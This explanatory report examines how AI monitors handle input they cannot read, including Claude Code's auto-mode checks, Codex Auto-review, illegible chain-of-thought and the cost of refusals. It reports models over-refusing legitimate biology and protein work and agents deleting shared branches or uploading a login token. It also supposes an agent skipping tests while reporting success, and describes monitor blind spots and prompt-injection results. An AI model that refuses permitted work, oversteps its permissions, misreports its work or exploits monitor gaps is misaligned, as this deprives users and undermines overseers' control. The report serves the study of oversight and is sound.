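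Some translators also refuse to translate harmful text, or soften it. When Astroware used language models to translate its training data, the models typically refused to translate between 5% and 20% of the harmful prompts in each language. One refusal was in Swahili, so a detector that searched for English phrases missed it, and it entered the training data labeled as harmless. In a live system, a monitor might receive such a refusal in place of the user's request and approve it.

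Translation checks are least reliable in the languages where they are most needed. Astroware had a second model confirm that each harmful prompt kept its meaning in translation. In a trial with Amharic, this model rejected 29 of 30 translations that other checks, including a manual review, had found accurate. The company switched the check off for several African languages. An operator who refused every message with an unverified translation would have refused nearly all of these, effectively blocking Amharic.

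Even a perfect translation can leave out context. *Opir* (2026), which describes another safety classifier, notes that some culturally specific harms have no equivalent in English. Zhang and colleagues had native speakers review 30 perfectly translated prompts that had produced very different results in the two languages. The reviewers found a cultural or conceptual mismatch in 12 of them, such as a racial slur that means little outside the United States.

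If the monitor checks an English translation but the guarded model answers the original, the two programs work from different texts, which creates the risk of a parser differential. Sending the translation to both would remove the difference, but any translation error would then also spoil the answer. For example, a Yoruba speaker who asked about a family recipe might get advice about a different dish.

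Training a multilingual classifier still involves translation, because developers usually make the training data by translating English examples. *IndicGuard* (2026), for example, describes a machine-translated dataset that has 33,416 entries in each of ten South Asian languages and keeps the original safety labels. Translating in advance leaves time to check the translations. *CultureGuard* (2025) translates each example back into English, classifies it again and keeps it only if the safety label hasn't changed.

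A live service has no trusted English original to compare with, but it could get two independent translations of a message and compare the monitor's verdicts on them. If the verdicts differed, the monitor may not have understood the message, which the operator would otherwise have no sign of. Matching verdicts would be weaker evidence that it had understood, since both translators could make the same mistake.

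## Should a monitor block an agent's action when it cannot tell what the action does?

A monitor should usually block an action it cannot interpret, because some actions are irreversible and an agent can often restate a blocked action in a form that the monitor can judge. An agent's command takes effect as soon as it runs, whereas a chatbot's answer has no effect until somebody reads it. Anthropic's log of its coding agent's mistakes includes a case where the agent misread an instruction and deleted branches (parallel versions of a project's code) from a shared server, and another where it uploaded an engineer's login token to an internal computing cluster.

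Refusing an agent also tends to be less disruptive than refusing a person, because the agent can retry immediately and has often just looked up the information the monitor lacks.

### The order of checks in Claude Code

Auto mode, in which a classifier approves actions in place of the user, is now the default for interactive sessions in Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code. Many actions never reach the classifier. Anthropic's documentation, as of November 2026, gives a fixed order in which the first matching step decides:

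1. Claude Code applies the user's own rules, which can allow a command, forbid it or require a prompt.
2. It allows actions that only read, and most edits to files in the project folder.
3. It sends nearly everything else to the classifier, including most shell commands (typed instructions to the computer's operating system).
4. If the classifier blocks the action, the agent receives a reason and carries on with the task.

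Edits in the project folder skip the classifier because programmers normally keep a record of earlier versions and can review what changed. Edits to the agent's own settings are not exempt. Auto mode also suspends broad permission rules, such as one allowing every Python command, because a Python program can do almost anything.

The classifier receives the user's messages, the agent's commands and the project's standing instructions. When Anthropic tried adding the agent's explanations and tool outputs, the classifier missed more actions that went beyond the user's wishes. It missed the fewest when it saw only the commands, but then it blocked actions that users had plainly asked for.

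Withholding outputs leaves the classifier without some information, and Anthropic supplies part of it separately. For example, before a command that would discard unsaved changes to code, Claude Code itself checks whether there are any and passes the answer to the classifier. The classifier gets this information without reading a web page or file that an attacker might have written.

### Blocking until the agent writes out the target

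One of Claude Code's rules covers forced deletions that the classifier cannot interpret. A forced deletion removes a folder and all its contents without asking for confirmation.

Suppose a developer asks the agent to delete last year's build of a shop's website. The agent looks up where the build is and proposes a command to delete the folder stored in OLD_BUILD, a variable that the computer replaces with its value when the command runs. The command deletes only the old build if the value is /shop/build-2025, but the entire website if it is /shop. The classifier cannot tell which, because the value appeared only in the output of an earlier command, which the classifier does not see. Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode* explains that the classifier therefore cannot check the target against its other rules on deletion.

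Claude Code blocks the command. The block clears if the user names the exact folder, or if the agent resends the command with /shop/build-2025 in place of the variable. The classifier can then apply its other rules, and may still block the deletion if the user never asked for it. Deletions whose target was clear from the start are unaffected.

This works well because the clearer version is the command that will run. If the monitor had instead asked the agent what OLD_BUILD contained, the agent could have answered wrongly, and the computer would still have deleted whatever the variable held. Handley and colleagues' normaliser similarly rewrote network traffic, but here the sender does the rewriting.

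Restating a command helps only when the missing information can be written into it. In the earlier example of "cancel my job", the agent had already included the identifier, abc123, and the classifier still could not tell whose job it was. To settle that, either the user has to name the job or the monitor needs access to the list that shows its owner.

The agent also needs the reason for a block. Without it, an agent whose deletion was blocked cannot tell whether to retry with the folder's name written out or give up. In September 2026, the agent received only the fixed text "Blocked by classifier" in most sessions. By late November, according to Anthropic's documentation, the message in most sessions named the rule that the action broke.

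A separate check covers deletions of critical folders, such as the user's home folder. If the shell might read a command differently than Claude Code did (a parser differential), Claude Code also treats the command as a possible dangerous deletion, even when no deletion is visible in it. Users cannot override this with a rule that allows the command.

A monitor that stops ambiguous commands also stops some harmless ones. For example, even in a mode that normally allows file edits without asking, Claude Code asks for permission before running one kind of Windows command that saves the text "It's done", because the apostrophe lets the command be read in two ways. The agent can avoid the permission prompt by passing the text differently.

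If Anthropic's classifier cannot establish whether an online code repository is public, it judges an upload's content by its other rules rather than blocking the upload for that reason alone. It makes sense to treat uploads differently from the deletion, because a programmer may upload code many times a day and the classifier can still check the code for passwords. With the deletion, the unknown folder is the main thing the classifier has to judge.

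### When the check gives no verdict

In auto mode, an action does not run if the classifier is overloaded, times out or returns an answer that Claude Code cannot parse. Auto mode therefore fails closed, unlike Azure's content filter. According to Anthropic's guide to error messages, such failures are usually brief and the agent usually retries by itself.

Claude Code now distinguishes these failures from a judgement that the action is unsafe. For example, a separate safety filter sometimes refuses to process the classifier's request because of something earlier in the conversation. Claude Code then sends the agent a message that the refusal is not a judgement on its action and that it should continue with other tasks. Earlier versions sent the same message they used for real blocks and counted the failure towards the limit on repeated blocks.

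Claude Code can also deny an action if another program changes the command after the check, because the verdict applies only to the earlier version. The agent can submit the changed command for a new check.

An overlong conversation needs a different remedy, since resending the same request will fail again. Claude Code blocks the action and tries to compact the conversation by replacing earlier parts with a summary. If it cannot, it asks the user to decide, provided the session is interactive and runs its own classifier requests. In an unattended run, it leaves the action undone and continues.

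If a user writes "wait until I review before deploying", the classifier blocks deployment because it rereads that message at every check. Anthropic warns that compacting the conversation may remove the message. The classifier could then confidently allow the deployment, and nothing would flag the check as failed. For a firm guarantee, Anthropic recommends a fixed rule that forbids the deploy command.

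When the classifier blocks three actions in a row, or 20 in a session, auto mode pauses and Claude Code goes back to asking the user. In the original design, an unattended run ended at this point, but according to the November documentation, the blocked action does not run and the agent keeps working. Where Anthropic's servers do the checking, Claude Code also stops the agent's current turn after ten responses in a row without a verdict.

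Blocking can do damage when it interrupts a sequence of actions. Suppose an agent takes a shop's website offline to update it, and the monitor's check then fails, blocking the command that would bring the site back. The site stays offline until the check recovers or somebody steps in. Failing closed is safest when each step leaves the system in a state that can last for a while.

### How OpenAI's Codex handles the same failures

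OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, relies more on a sandbox, a restricted environment that limits which files the agent can change and whether it can use the internet. The agent works without review inside the sandbox. When it needs to act outside it, it asks for approval, and a feature called Auto-review can send the request to a second agent instead of the user.

OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* states that an action does not run if Codex cannot build the reviewer's prompt, the review fails, or the reviewer's answer cannot be parsed. A timeout also blocks the action, but Codex reports it separately. According to OpenAI's *Auto-review*, the agent is told that a timeout alone does not prove that its action is unsafe.

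| | Claude Code auto mode | Codex Auto-review |
|---|---|---|
| What the reviewer receives about the agent's work | Its commands, without most read-only lookups | Its relevant commands, their outputs and its visible updates |
| The check times out | The action does not run | The action does not run |
| The verdict is malformed | The action does not run | The action does not run |
| Repeated denials | After 3 in a row or 20 in a session, Claude Code asks the user | After 3 in a row or 10 of the last 50 reviews in a turn, Codex stops the turn |

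The two products treat missing verdicts the same way but give their monitors different context. Codex's reviewer receives tool outputs and can occasionally look things up, so it might be able to find out who owns job abc123. But it may also read instructions that an attacker has planted in those outputs.

In July 2026, Trajectory Labs, a company commissioned by Anthropic, tested both products against planted instructions. It tried 72 scenarios ten times on each model. With Auto-review on, 5.83% of attempts succeeded against GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex, compared with 19.03% in Codex's full-access mode. None succeeded against three Claude models in auto mode. This is weak evidence for withholding outputs, because only 0.09% of attempts succeeded against Anthropic's latest models even without auto mode. OpenAI has also updated Auto-review since the test.

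After a denial, Codex instructs the agent not to use a workaround to get the same result. The agent must find a materially safer way or ask the user. The user can approve one exact action for one retry, but the reviewer checks it again and can still deny it.

Few agent actions need a reviewer's decision. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) gives an illustrative snapshot of 10,000 actions inside OpenAI. Of these, 9,280 stayed within the sandbox, and an automated reviewer approved 713 of the other 720 and denied seven. After four of the denials the agent found a safer way to proceed, and after the other three it stopped to ask the user. Manual approval would have interrupted users 720 times. These proportions depend heavily on how a company configures its sandbox.

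### How often the checks are wrong

In Anthropic's test of its two-pass classifier, described earlier, the slower second pass cut false positives from 8.5% to 0.4% but raised misses from 6.6% to 17%. Of the actions it re-examined, the second pass therefore allowed about 95% of the harmless ones and about 11% of the dangerous ones.

Anthropic found the same pattern on 1,000 artificial attempts to send private data out of a company. The first pass missed about 18, and the two passes together missed about 57.

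Even a false positive rate of 0.4% would be a nuisance if every false alarm ended the session. An agent that took 200 harmless actions would have about a 55% chance of at least one false alarm, assuming the errors were independent. But the agent can carry on after a false alarm, and usually needs only one retry.

In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had recognised the danger but misjudged whether the user had consented to the action. For example, a user might say "clean up the PR" (a proposed set of code changes), and the agent might respond with a force-push, which can overwrite the shared history of the code. The command is readable, so a rule against unreadable actions would not stop it.

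Anthropic's current rules define consent more narrowly. According to its documentation, telling the agent "you can force-push" does not authorize a force-push, because the user must also name what makes the action dangerous, such as the branch. Anthropic's configuration guide also lists hard denials, including sending private data outside, that no statement by the user can authorize in auto mode.

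Newer figures come from different tests, so they do not show whether the classifier has improved. Auto mode blocked 89% of the dangerous commands in a study that Anthropic published in August 2026. Trębacz and colleagues report that Codex's reviewer denied 90.3% of artificial cases in which an agent overstepped its instructions. *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026), a collection of customer accounts published by Anthropic, reports that about 10% of sessions at the payroll company Gusto since mid-May included a denial. That figure does not measure how often the classifier was right.

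### Whether a person is a safe fallback

Both products ask the user when the agent cannot find an acceptable way to proceed. This assumes that the user will judge the action at least as well as the monitor would.

Anthropic reported in August 2026 that Claude Code's users approved 97% of permission prompts. Most of the commands were probably harmless, so the high approval rate alone does not prove that users were careless. Users rejected 39% of the agent's proposed plans, which suggests that they pay more attention to plans, but someone may reject a safe plan because they want different work done.

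Anthropic's controlled study tested attention more directly. A research vendor recruited 1,053 paid testers to work on coding tasks in a test environment. The testers knew they were taking part in an evaluation, but not which behaviour it would measure. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command. The command never ran, so approving it did no harm.

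The testers rejected 143 of the commands (13.6%). Auto mode blocked 937 from the same set. Anthropic also reports how often one caught a command that the other missed, and the rest of this table follows from those figures.

| | Tester rejected the command | Tester approved the command |
|---|---|---|
| Auto mode blocked it | 137 | 800 |
| Auto mode allowed it | 6 | 110 |

Auto mode allowed 116 dangerous commands. If testers had also reviewed every command, they would have caught only about six of these, raising the total caught from 937 to 943.

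Testers also rejected fewer dangerous commands as prompts accumulated, from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Fatigue is a plausible explanation, but the testers who got through many prompts may have clicked quickly from the start.

The study probably overstates how badly a careful developer would do. The testers were not working on their own code, and developers whose own work is at risk have more reason to read each command. The results also cover only dangerous commands, so a monitor that blocked everything would have scored 100%. Anthropic doesn't report how many harmless commands the testers or auto mode blocked in the study.

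Anthropic has a commercial interest in the result because it sells Claude Code. It published the study in the announcement that made auto mode the default, where it also claimed that business users who adopted auto mode completed about 25% more code changes. The gap between 13.6% and 89% is too large to dismiss on that ground, but an independent study with developers working on their own projects would be better evidence.

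The same announcement reports that, among real user sessions flagged by Anthropic's safety systems, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a serious harmful action that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% in auto mode. But users chose their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different work. A model graded the harm, and the sessions came only from people who had agreed to share their data.

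None of this shows how well people judge an occasional question about an action the monitor could not interpret. A developer who gets three questions instead of 720 has more time for each and more reason to suspect something unusual. Anthropic still recommends reviewing high-stakes changes to live systems by hand, which is good advice only if people do better there than the testers did. Vorwerck describes one customer who works this way, a cloud engineer at Gusto who leaves auto mode when working on live infrastructure and verifies each action himself.

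A monitor also cannot fall back on a person when nobody is at the keyboard. When Claude Code asks in a terminal about deleting a critical folder, auto mode gives the user two minutes to respond, and any key press stops the countdown. If the user doesn't respond, Claude Code denies the deletion and tells the agent what to do instead, according to Anthropic's documentation. After three unanswered prompts, it immediately denies further deletions of this kind until the user sends a new message. A user who returns later can read the command and run it themselves, so their absence usually causes only a delay.

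## What should happen when a model's own reasoning cannot be read?

Claude Code's action check never receives the agent's written reasoning, but some other monitors do. The one described in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reads it alongside the model's actions. This helps only if the monitor can understand the reasoning, which can drift into fragments, mixed languages or private shorthand without any attempt to hide something. Unreadable reasoning is a good reason to examine the model's next action more closely, but it doesn't usually justify refusing that action.

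### What current models write

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, two versions of one model released in June 2026, describes the model's reasoning as denser and harder to interpret than that of its predecessors. The reasoning contains more jargon and, in rare cases, almost completely illegible passages.

The worst cases came from training. Anthropic had AI models summarise several hundred thousand training transcripts, and researchers reviewed the summaries. In a few kinds of long task, the model invented jargon and used odd punctuation and emojis. On one card puzzle, its reasoning began in ordinary language but gradually became incomprehensible in most of the long attempts. A published excerpt joins card names with hyphens and arrows, puts skull emojis after what seem to be dead ends, and includes the German word for "damn". In a separate test, the model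 put the Chinese word for "prove" in the middle of an English sentence.

The excerpt looks more like a player's private notes than a code. Anthropic found little sign of deceptive behaviour in the training transcripts, and the model usually returned to normal prose shortly before it used a tool or answered a person. But the review used AI-written summaries, which may be least reliable for transcripts that make no sense, so it could have missed something in those passages.

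Anthropic also ran about 2,900 test sessions and had another model score the behaviour in them. Illegible reasoning was clearly more of a problem than in three earlier Claude models. Misleading reasoning, which gives a reader the wrong idea of what the model will answer, was about as common as in two of them and much rarer than in the third. Reasoning can therefore become harder to read without becoming more misleading.

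It is less clear how newer Claude models compare. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) reports that testers found the November models communicated more clearly than earlier ones, but a model could write clearer answers while its reasoning stayed dense.

OpenAI's main difficulty with GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, is that the model often writes too little reasoning. OpenAI gave Astra various tasks and asked a second model what Astra had done, for example whether a planted hint had influenced its answer. When the second model could see only the reasoning, it generally did worse with Astra than with the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol, mostly because Astra's reasoning was shorter and often left out or weakened the evidence. Astra also produced empty or nearly empty reasoning more often than Sol.

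Astra needs less written reasoning than its predecessor. UK AISI measured how hard a maths problem each model can solve without writing any reasoning, with difficulty expressed as a length of time. The card reports 30.9 minutes for Astra and 3.6 minutes for GPT-5.6 Sol.

### How researchers measure legibility

*A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Emmons, Zimmermann and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2025) proposes having a language model follow written instructions to score reasoning from 0 to 4 on legibility and coverage. Legibility is how well the person who asked the question could follow the reasoning. Coverage is how much of the reasoning needed to reach the answer appears in the text.

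| What the model writes before answering "5" | Legibility | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| A complete solution in English | 4 | 4 |
| A complete solution in German | 0 | 4 |
| Only that it must take the square root of 25 | 4 | 2 |
| A daydream in which clouds take the shape of the sums | 2 | 2 |
| Random letters | 0 | 0 |

The German solution gets no marks for legibility because Emmons and colleagues assume that the reader knows only the language of the question. They chose this strict rule because a monitor should flag an unexpected change of language, though they accept that the rule may not suit tasks such as translation.

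To test the scoring, the researchers took clear reasoning and damaged it, for example by encoding it or switching languages every few words. Legibility fell from nearly 100% of the maximum to between 0% and 50%. They then scored five models of the time on hard exam questions and puzzles. Average legibility ranged from 97.3% to 99.9%, and average coverage from 95.3% to 99.4%. With a smaller model as the grader, the lowest legibility average was 93.6%.

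These high scores are consistent with Anthropic's findings, because the models were older and the questions were unlike the long training tasks in which Anthropic saw the worst reasoning. Emmons and colleagues also left out every wrong answer, because a confused model may write confusing text and they wanted to measure legibility separately from ability. The scores therefore leave out some of the confused reasoning that a monitor would have to deal with.

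The scores also depend on the reader. *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models* (2026) notes that earlier definitions of legibility relied on people or strong models as judges. It warns that reasoning can be coherent line by line and still skip steps that only a strong model could fill in. A small monitor might therefore fail to follow reasoning that a larger one rated fully legible.

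*Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Davies and Bearman, 2026) reviews what Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had published by mid-October 2026. All three companies provide some evidence on legibility, but they define and test it differently, so outsiders cannot easily compare them. Davies and Bearman want every developer to publish an average legibility score on the 0-to-4 scale, using an AI grader checked against human ratings, as Google DeepMind already does. Google DeepMind describes the reasoning of its Gemini 4 Argon model as legible, although the model is harder to monitor than earlier ones.

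A legibility score alone would miss much of the problem with Astra, because a model could write one clear sentence, do the rest of its reasoning internally, and still score 4. A coverage score would reveal the missing steps, at least on problems hard enough to need them.

### Treating unreadable reasoning as a warning

A monitor could raise an alarm whenever it cannot interpret the reasoning. The advantage is that the monitor only has to detect that it cannot do so.

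The objection is that the alarm would sound most often on long, difficult tasks, where shorthand seems most likely to develop. On Anthropic's card puzzle, the alarm would have interrupted most of the long attempts, even though the model was apparently just trying to solve it. People who get many such alarms are likely to stop reading them carefully.

Passing the text to a person may not help, because the person may not understand it either. According to Davies and Bearman, OpenAI added "plain-language interpretations" to the extracts of reasoning in its report on misbehaving agents. An interpretation gives a reviewer somewhere to start, but it is harder to check than a translation from a language such as Faroese, because nobody is fluent in a model's private shorthand.

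An alarm for garbled text would also fail to catch cases where the model writes no reasoning. Extending the alarm to those cases would create more false alarms, since a model can answer simple questions, such as what the capital of France is, without writing out any reasoning.

A warning that a model's reasoning is unreadable is more useful if the operator's response depends on what the model does next. Suppose an agent writes a page of unintelligible notes and then looks up a train timetable. The operator can record the incident and let the agent continue. If the agent instead proposes to pay an invoice, the operator has reason to hold the payment until someone has compared it with the order, because a wrong payment would be harder to undo.

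### Judging the action alone

Another option is to ignore unreadable reasoning and check only what the model does. OpenAI's tests suggest that this would be enough for many of the most serious cases, because highly destructive actions look incriminating on their own. A monitor that saw only actions and final answers also did better with Astra than with GPT-5.6 Sol. In some tests this was because Astra's answers disclosed more of what had influenced them, but OpenAI attributed other gains to the monitor's mistakes about the older model.

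Checking only actions works less well when misconduct looks like an honest mistake. Suppose a company asks an agent to test its payment software, and the agent reports no faults in a program that has several. The agent may have lacked the skill to find them, or it may have skipped the difficult tests and reported success anyway. The report would be the same either way, but the reasoning might show which happened. In OpenAI's tests of Astra, monitors that could read the reasoning again did better.

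A monitor can use whatever reasoning it can interpret and rely on the model's actions where it can't, so operators don't have to make this choice for the whole system. Claude's return to normal prose before a tool call may give the monitor something useful to read, although Claude may have made the important decision earlier, in shorthand. If more and more of the reasoning becomes unreadable or disappears, the monitor will end up judging by actions alone without anyone having decided that it should. Operators need to track how often the monitor relies on actions alone.

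### Running the task again

An operator could discard the result and ask the model to start again, since a model rarely writes the same text twice. This can work for a maths problem or a draft report, but it is much less useful once an agent has sent an email, because a second run cannot unsend it.

When a model's second attempt is readable, its reasoning explains only the second result. Suppose an agent writes a page of gibberish and recommends rejecting a loan application, then tries again and makes the same recommendation with clear reasons. The operator still can't be sure why the agent recommended rejection the first time, so they should use the second result with its reasoning rather than attach that reasoning to the first result.

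Rerunning a task can also produce unreadable reasoning again. Suppose each attempt has an independent 70% chance of becoming unreadable. After the original run and three more, about 24% of tasks (0.7⁴) would still have no readable version, and the operator would have paid for four runs of each of those tasks.

Rerunning a task under different conditions may work better than repeating it unchanged. OpenAI found that longer reasoning was generally more informative to monitors, and much of Astra's disadvantage disappeared when its reasoning was longer. An operator who received an almost empty explanation could therefore rerun the task with a setting that makes the model reason for longer. That might backfire with a model like Claude Mythos 5, whose reasoning deteriorated during long attempts. Dividing the task into shorter parts would make more sense for such a model. Neither company reports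 testing these remedies.

### Training for readable reasoning

The most ambitious option is to prevent the problem by training models to produce readable reasoning. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (2026) describes an objective and a training procedure for making reasoning easier to monitor.

The main objection is that a penalty for unreadable text rewards readable text, whether or not the text reflects how the model reached its answer. A teacher who takes marks off for messy working may get neat working from a pupil who did the sum in her head. That working is easy to read but is of little help in finding where the pupil went wrong.

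Such training could leave a monitor worse off. When a monitor cannot read the reasoning, the operator at least knows that something is missing, but a monitor that reads a plausible but unrelated explanation may confidently approve the action, as in the earlier cases where a monitor misread an input.

Models can produce misleading explanations even without training that penalizes unreadable reasoning. In one of OpenAI's tests with health questions, an added cue shifted Astra's answers, but Astra's reasoning contained what looked like an independent justification. OpenAI is fairly confident that it did not significantly grade Astra's reasoning directly during training. The result is therefore an example of the failure, but it does not show that a penalty for unreadable text caused it.

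Emmons and colleagues advise against using their own scores as a training target. If developers reward a model for a high score, the score may rise because the model has learned to satisfy the grader, and developers lose a way to notice that its reasoning has deteriorated. Davies and Bearman cite a related danger, that penalising particular content may teach a model to keep bad intentions out of its reasoning without changing its behaviour. Penalising poor grammar or invented words seems less dangerous than penalising admissions of cheating, but a model could still avoid the penalty by writing readable filler.

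Some developers therefore avoid training on the reasoning. Anthropic described this as its continuing practice in the system card for Claude Opus 4.5, an earlier model. But this does not guarantee that the reasoning will stay informative, as Astra shows. *Reward Misspecification Degrades Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) lists several ways that training can affect reasoning indirectly. For example, a grader may accidentally receive the reasoning along with the answer. Even if the grader sees only the answer, the same model writes both, so training that changes how it answers can also change how it reasons. The paper's own experiments concern another cause, rewards that fail to capture what the developer wants.

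Changing the training data may be safer than scoring the reasoning. *Monitorability as a Free Gift* (Xiong, Chen and Lakkaraju, 2026) studied models trained on problems with checkable answers. The models' reasoning sometimes became more informative, although the training did not aim for this. The effect depended heavily on the data, particularly on its variety and on whether it included practice in following instructions. Getting better at solving problems did not by itself make models more transparent.

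Xiong and colleagues traced the gains in monitoring scores mainly to more predictable responses and closer attention to the prompt, not to greater dependence on the written reasoning. A rise in these scores therefore doesn't show that the model relies more on that reasoning to produce its answer. One way to check is to alter or remove parts of the reasoning and see whether the model does worse. If it still solves the problem just as well, those parts probably contributed little to the answer.

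### Whether any laboratory has a rule

None of the three laboratories appears to have published a rule for what a monitor should do when it cannot read a model's reasoning. Anthropic told its 2025 classifier to flag conversations it could not understand, but that instruction covered conversations with users, not a model's own reasoning.

OpenAI comes closest, with a promise not to accept a further decline in how well it can monitor its models "beyond a limit" unless it finds new ways to show that a model's good behaviour carries over to unfamiliar situations. It has not said what the limit is. The promise also covers monitoring in general, so an operator can't use it to decide whether to allow a payment that follows a page of unreadable reasoning.

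OpenAI released Astra despite the decline it had measured, citing tests in which the model was more likely than its predecessor to respect safety and security restrictions. Davies and Bearman conclude that the damage to a laboratory's reputation from disclosing such a decline may not be enough to prevent it. A firmer rule could use the legibility score they propose, but a laboratory would still have to decide which score is too low and which actions should wait when a model scores below that.

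## What does refusing cost, and when is it worth the price?

Refusing unreadable input is worthwhile when the harm it prevents outweighs the trouble it causes innocent people. The algebra is simple, but an operator needs to know what share of unreadable items are harmful, and nobody appears to have published that figure.

### Who sends unreadable material for ordinary reasons

Programmers probably send most of the inputs that monitors cannot interpret. A developer whose website has crashed might paste in an error log that contains a login token, an image stored as thousands of letters and digits, and a customer's name whose accented letters have turned into symbols. The developer isn't hiding anything and may not understand much of the log either. Scientists send similar material. A protein sequence can be several hundred letters without a space, and chemists can write a molecule as a line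 of letters, brackets and numbers.

Other people ask about codes because they are curious or need to open a file. *Gandalf the Red* (2025), a study of language model security, includes a hand-written list of harmless requests that look almost suspicious. In one, a pupil who didn't understand a lesson on ciphers asks how to encode a word. In another, someone wants to change the character encoding of a text document.

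Most people speak more than one language, and most of those people also switch between them, according to *Strategies of Code-switching in Human-Machine Dialogs* (2025). In *Beyond Bilingual* (2026), a study of multilingual users, between 28% and 67% of participants switched languages at least once during a short conversation, depending on the chatbot and the topic. These percentages are rough because the study's two groups had only 24 and 18 people.

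A monitor that reads a coding agent's tool results receives a lot of machine output. *SWE-chat* (2026), a collection of logs from developers who chose to record their sessions, contained more than 229,000 user prompts and 2 million tool calls by September 2026, or about nine calls per prompt. Each call may return a list of files, a page of error messages or the contents of a program.

### How much of it there is

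Public collections of chatbot conversations give only a rough idea of how common code, technical requests and languages other than English are. *WildChat* (Zhao, Ren and colleagues, 2024) began with a million ChatGPT conversations and later grew to 3.2 million. *Developer-LLM Conversations* (2025) found program code in the chatbot's replies in 18.4% of the larger version. *ShareChat* (Yan, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) gathered 142,808 publicly shared conversations from five chatbots. About 12% of the requests were for technical help. English accounted for 61.8% of the conversations, Japanese for 18%, and 93 other languages for the rest.

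These figures measure how often people bring technical or foreign-language material to a chatbot, not how often a monitor fails to read it, since many classifiers can read Python and Japanese. There seems to be no public count of messages that contain encoded data, chemical notation or garbled text. Any such count would apply only to a particular monitor, because monitors may differ in what they can read.

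It is hard to count how many conversations contain code or are in a given language. Researchers often find code by searching for the formatting marks that set it apart, and *User Misconceptions of LLM-Based Conversational Programming Assistants* (2025) acknowledges that its search missed Python code that people had pasted without a label. Code can also mislead language detectors. *WildCode Revisited* (2025) examined 82,843 WildChat conversations that contained code, and WildChat's own labels classified 48,391 of them as English. When the researchers removed the code and ran a detector on the remaining text, it classified only 34,478 as English. A monitor with a similar detector might therefore accept a conversation as English because of its code, even though the person was writing in a language the monitor doesn't support.

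The gap also affects tools for spotting encoded text. *MIRAGE* (2026) describes a probe that raised no false alarms on 1,489 responses from four models, which suggests a false-alarm rate below about 0.25%. But these responses came from standard safety tests, and according to the paper, the result sets no tight limit on the rate for harmless traffic that resembles an encoding. An operator deciding whether to refuse encoded text needs the false-alarm rate for error logs and protein sequences, which the test did not measure.

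Even less is known about how much unreadable material is harmful. The nearest public figures come from running OpenAI's moderation tool on readable chats. It flagged 2.9% of user messages in ShareChat, compared with 3.08% and 6.05% in two earlier collections. The tool also flags messages that are merely abusive or sexual, and people seldom publish their attempts to attack a chatbot, so the true share for unreadable messages could be far lower or far higher than 2.9%.

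### What recent refusals have cost

Most evidence about the downsides of refusing comes from requests that monitors can read. In June 2026, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 with safeguards it had deliberately made too strict. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reports that the safeguards triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions on average and acknowledges that some of the requests they caught were harmless. Anthropic's earlier classifiers had refused 0.05% of traffic, though that figure counts single exchanges rather than sessions and covers different topics.

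Fable 5's strictest rule covered biology. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) explains that the company blocked almost all biology questions at launch because misuse could be catastrophic, though it knew that most of the people asking were innocent. Refining the classifier first would have delayed the whole release by weeks or months. Refusing biology questions therefore let everyone else use the model sooner, a benefit that a count of wrongful refusals leaves out.

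Anthropic also made each refusal less disruptive. When the classifier flagged a question, the system sent it to an older, less capable model, so someone asking about a blood test usually still got an answer. In August the company retrained the classifier on more detailed rules, which cut these fallbacks by about 85% in its tests. The retrained classifier still blocked professional work in areas such as virology and toxicology.

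Users still found the refusals disruptive. *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reports that harmless requests had set off the safeguards and that some sessions stopped mid-task. *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (Axios, 2026) quotes the founder of a company that routes requests between models, who said his customers wanted to rely less on Claude partly for this reason. This is one founder's account of his customers, but it shows why a vendor may count lost sales as a cost of refusing.

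A refusal is more disruptive in the middle of a long automated task. *RefusalBench* (Weidener, Brkić and colleagues, 2026) studied models that direct protein design, where software predicts a structure, designs a sequence and then tests it in a simulation. If the model refuses at any step, the process ends and the researcher gets nothing. In an earlier test cited in the paper, three of six leading models refused every task.

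Weidener and colleagues gave 19 models the same 141 prompts, in sets of three that asked for the same kind of work on a harmless protein, a borderline one and one with possible military or criminal uses. Individual models flatly refused anywhere from 0.1% to 94.6% of the prompts. Some of this variation reflects caution about dangerous proteins, so the researchers also measured how well each model's refusals separated the dangerous cases from the harmless ones. Grok 4.20 did this best, although six models refused more often. Claude Opus 4.7 scored 65% lower than its predecessors and was no better at detecting the dangerous cases, so its extra refusals apparently blocked legitimate work.

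The researchers work for a company that had encountered such refusals, and AI judges classified the answers. Even so, the comparison shows that a system can refuse far more often without preventing more harm. The same could happen with unreadable input if the monitor mostly refuses error logs and most attackers write in plain English.

### A rule for deciding

Chow (1970), in *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff*, worked out the best rule for when a pattern-recognition system should reject an item instead of naming it. *Regression with Cost-based Rejection* (2023) gives the rule in its modern form. If a wrong answer carries a loss of 1 and declining to answer carries a loss of *c*, the system should decline whenever its likeliest answer has a probability of 1 − *c* or less. For example, if a misdirected letter costs a pound and a clerk's time costs ten pence, a machine that reads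 postcodes should hand over every envelope it is no more than 90% sure of.

In Chow's work, rejecting an item means leaving it unclassified so that someone else can deal with it. *Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues, 2021) describes handing such cases to a human expert. An operator can do the same with unreadable input, but when nobody is available to review it, the operator has to let it through or refuse it. The two possible mistakes then have very different consequences, so the calculation has to weigh each separately.

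Let *p* be the chance that an unreadable item is harmful, *H* the loss from letting a harmful one through, and *C* the loss from refusing a harmless one. Correct decisions carry no loss.

1. Letting the item through costs *H* if it is harmful, so the average cost is *pH*.
2. Refusing the item costs *C* if it is harmless, so the average cost is (1 − *p*)*C*.
3. Refusing is cheaper when *pH* > (1 − *p*)*C*.
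4. Adding *pC* to both sides gives *p*(*C* + *H*) > *C*, which means that refusing is cheaper when

*p* > *C* ÷ (*C* + *H*)

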